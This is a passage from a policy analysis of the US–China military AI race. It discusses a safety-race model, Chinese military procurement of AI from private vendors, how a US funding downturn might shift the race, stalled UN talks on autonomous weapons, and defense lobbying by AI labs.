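| Only their own | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Military secrecy would move labs from knowing everyone's capability toward knowing only their own. That makes a disaster more likely when μ is 1 and less likely when μ is 2, and nobody knows which value fits AI better. The model also assumes that teams without information still judge the odds correctly. Real governments may exaggerate a rival's secret progress and so take more risks than the formulas predict.

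### What the model leaves out

In the model, all competitors pursue the same prize. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Chan (2026)). If he is right, an American lab that cuts corners to reach AGI first may be racing mainly against other American labs. Military planners in both countries could still compete over narrower systems, such as drones or tools for cyberattacks.

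In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. The objection also applies to military customers, since an army has little use for a system that fails in the field.

In the two-team example, a regulator that could hold both teams to a safety level of at least 0.7 would stop the follower from choosing less safety than the leader, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 30%. If the regulator could bind only the leader, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 60%. Labs often use this argument against national rules, but it depends on the follower being close enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.6, the leader would choose complete safety without any regulator.

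The model also does not account for when powerful AI arrives. A slump that delayed it by two years would give researchers two more years to learn how to control it, which could matter more than anything in the formulas. The model is therefore useful for working out in which direction a change might shift the outcome, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### What the Chinese military buys

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown's CSET, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned.

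Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but state-owned companies won most of the money. Among contracts whose notices gave a value, state-owned companies received $242.9 million and nontraditional vendors $100.8 million. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won the most contracts, 92, followed by a state-owned electronics group with 90. The top nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

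Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That total can't be compared directly with American spending, because McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts and lacked some notices from early 2023. Some vendors may also have ties to the state that they don't advertise.

McFaul and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies bid for such small sums. A public contract can lead to others that are open only by invitation, and military work can be more profitable than civilian sales, where competition keeps prices down. The forecasters similarly argue that poor profits in the civilian market make military work more attractive to American labs. But the study didn't test whether companies with falling sales bid more often. Beijing has also been encouraging civilian companies to enter the defense market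 for more than a decade, which could explain the pattern even if their civilian sales hadn't weakened.

The notices mostly predate the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models became widely known in early 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies lead state-owned ones in selling DeepSeek-based tools to the military. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* finds that the military's published requests are unusually specific about sensitive capabilities, probably to reach commercial suppliers.

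China's military has more recently sought several leading Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes purchasing records that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November. In October 2024, the military wanted models from the lab Zhipu for an office network. In May 2026, it asked about using four families of models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, to write software on a network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a training facility and mentioned "intelligent attack". These records show what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

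All four families include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese military can therefore use a lab's model without paying the lab, and the lab can do little to stop it. A Chinese lab could become important to the military while earning almost nothing from it, so defense dependence, which measures income, would not reveal the connection.

Some Chinese AI companies may also have closer links to the military. The committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and did not say what the visitors discussed. In June, the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu among the companies it says support China's military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba,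 Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026).

### Could a US downturn help Chinese labs?

American labs depend on private investors and customers. Chinese labs also have private money but get more state support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, writes that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they have reason to stress Beijing's role.

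*Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes American labs as concentrating their money on advanced models that need enormous computing power. China, which has less access to the best chips, has favored open models and rapid adoption across its economy. If investors stopped paying for data centers, the American approach would suffer more.

Chatham House built its December 2025 scenario on this difference. In it, American labs short of money raise their prices and concentrate on defense and customers who can pay more. Chinese companies win the customers who can't, especially in poorer countries, by offering cheap models together with infrastructure projects. Once a government has built its services on Chinese models, switching becomes expensive. Chinese AI becomes the standard in much of the world, as Chinese solar panels did, and Beijing gains opportunities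 to spy on users or cut them off.

American companies are already adopting Chinese models without a downturn. Airbnb told House investigators that it used customized Qwen models for customer support, and the House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese models in wide use at American companies. These companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. American labs' sales were growing fast at the time. CNAS (2026) also attributes the spread of Chinese systems to open release and aggressive pricing, and warns that dependence on these systems gives Beijing leverage.

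The weakest step in the scenario is the American retreat from the civilian market. If sales fell, labs would have idle computers and good reason to cut prices, making it harder for Chinese companies to undersell them. Higher prices are more likely after a fall in funding, when a lab still has plenty of customers but no longer has investors to cover its losses. In either case, defense spending is too small to sustain the largest labs, so they would still need civilian customers.

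Chinese models might not stay cheap and widely available. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer for a model, so this kind of adoption brings developers users but no revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Both the license terms and the restrictions would slow the spread of Chinese models that Chatham House predicts.

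American labs that take military work could lose foreign customers in another way. Chatham House's 2026 research paper argues that a lab may lose other countries' trust if it works closely with a government they see as coercive. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict Europe's access to important technology. European customers might turn to European suppliers rather than Chinese ones, even if the European models were worse. An American lab that replaced some lost sales with a Pentagon contract might then lose more sales abroad.

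### Would a slower race be a safer one?

A downturn could also ease the race. If American labs had less to spend on training, their models would improve more slowly, and Chinese labs would have less catching up to do.

Chinese progress might slow too, because it depends partly on American models, and a lab that trains on another lab's outputs can't easily overtake it. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee makes a similar charge about China's leading commercial developers.

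But Chinese labs could keep catching up for a while by copying existing models. The gap is already small in some areas. In September 2026, an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. If American labs stalled for a year, they could lose a five-month lead.

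In the race model, a smaller lead makes the winner less careful. A downturn would therefore be more likely to make the race safer if it slowed both countries, and more dangerous if state funding let China continue at full speed while the US slowed. A slowdown in both countries is more plausible at the start of a slump, because Chinese labs depend on American models. The difference in funding would matter more the longer the slump lasted.

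The US government's response might matter most. If officials saw the US lead over China shrinking, they could put public money into American labs and demand faster military use in return. The race would then continue even after private investors had withdrawn.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The regulator in the two-team example helps most when it binds both sides. Countries have been trying to agree on shared limits for autonomous weapons, one military use of AI. On November 21, 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate rules for particular kinds of weapons, agreed in Geneva to start drafting an international text.

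The decision was much weaker than most states wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding agreement by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so under the final text states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The text also drops a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any member can block it.

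Løvold works for an organization that promotes international law and is openly disappointed with the result, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes it to American and Russian opposition. In September, the two countries had forced negotiators to remove a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

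Governments made this decision, and AI labs' need for money doesn't explain it. The American government opposed binding rules when the largest labs earned very little of their revenue from the Pentagon, and Russia's position had nothing to do with American labs' finances.

A downturn could still affect later talks. Governments that expected slower progress might be less afraid of losing a decisive advantage by accepting a limit. But if the US had come to rely on its labs' military work, or was paying to keep them open, its negotiators would have another reason to protect that work. Chatham House expects the two countries' rules to diverge after a crash, with China emphasizing civilian uses and the West military ones. The Chinese military's purchases make that contrast doubtful, and an agreement would have to cover both countries' weapons.

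### Would labs lobby against limits?

A lab that earned much of its income from weapons would have a reason to oppose limits on them. The best figures on defense lobbying by AI companies come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which studied the same nine companies whose defense funding it had added up. Their lobbying spending rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

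These figures don't show that labs lobby against weapons limits, because they cover lobbying on all defense issues and include companies that aren't AI labs. Much of the technology industry's public lobbying concerns purchasing. Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, for example, have urged the Pentagon to make more use of the kind of flexible agreement the labs signed in 2025. The $7.7 million is also only about 0.1% of the $5.8 billion earmarked for the nine companies' defense work.

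The rise is also part of a much broader increase in AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues. Lobbying totals leave out other kinds of influence. The Army has commissioned four technology executives as officers, including one from Meta and two who had worked at OpenAI, and several senior defense officials came from companies or investment firms in the field.

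Labs might even support some limits. Google and OpenAI both say they oppose the use of their AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, although Google adds the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports critics' objection that the contract language behind these promises isn't legally binding. A law would make the limits binding, which would help a lab that meant its promise because rivals could no longer win its contracts by dropping the same limit, though a lab that made the promise only for publicity would prefer no law.

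AI labs can show what rules they want for military AI by how they respond to a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also ban using AI to track or profile people in the US. But Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

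American lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed with officials, but not which side it took. To find out whether defense income changes a lab's position, researchers would need the amendments and letters each lab sent to Congress. They could then check whether labs that came to depend more on the Pentagon began to oppose limits they had once supported, and whether labs with little military income kept supporting them.
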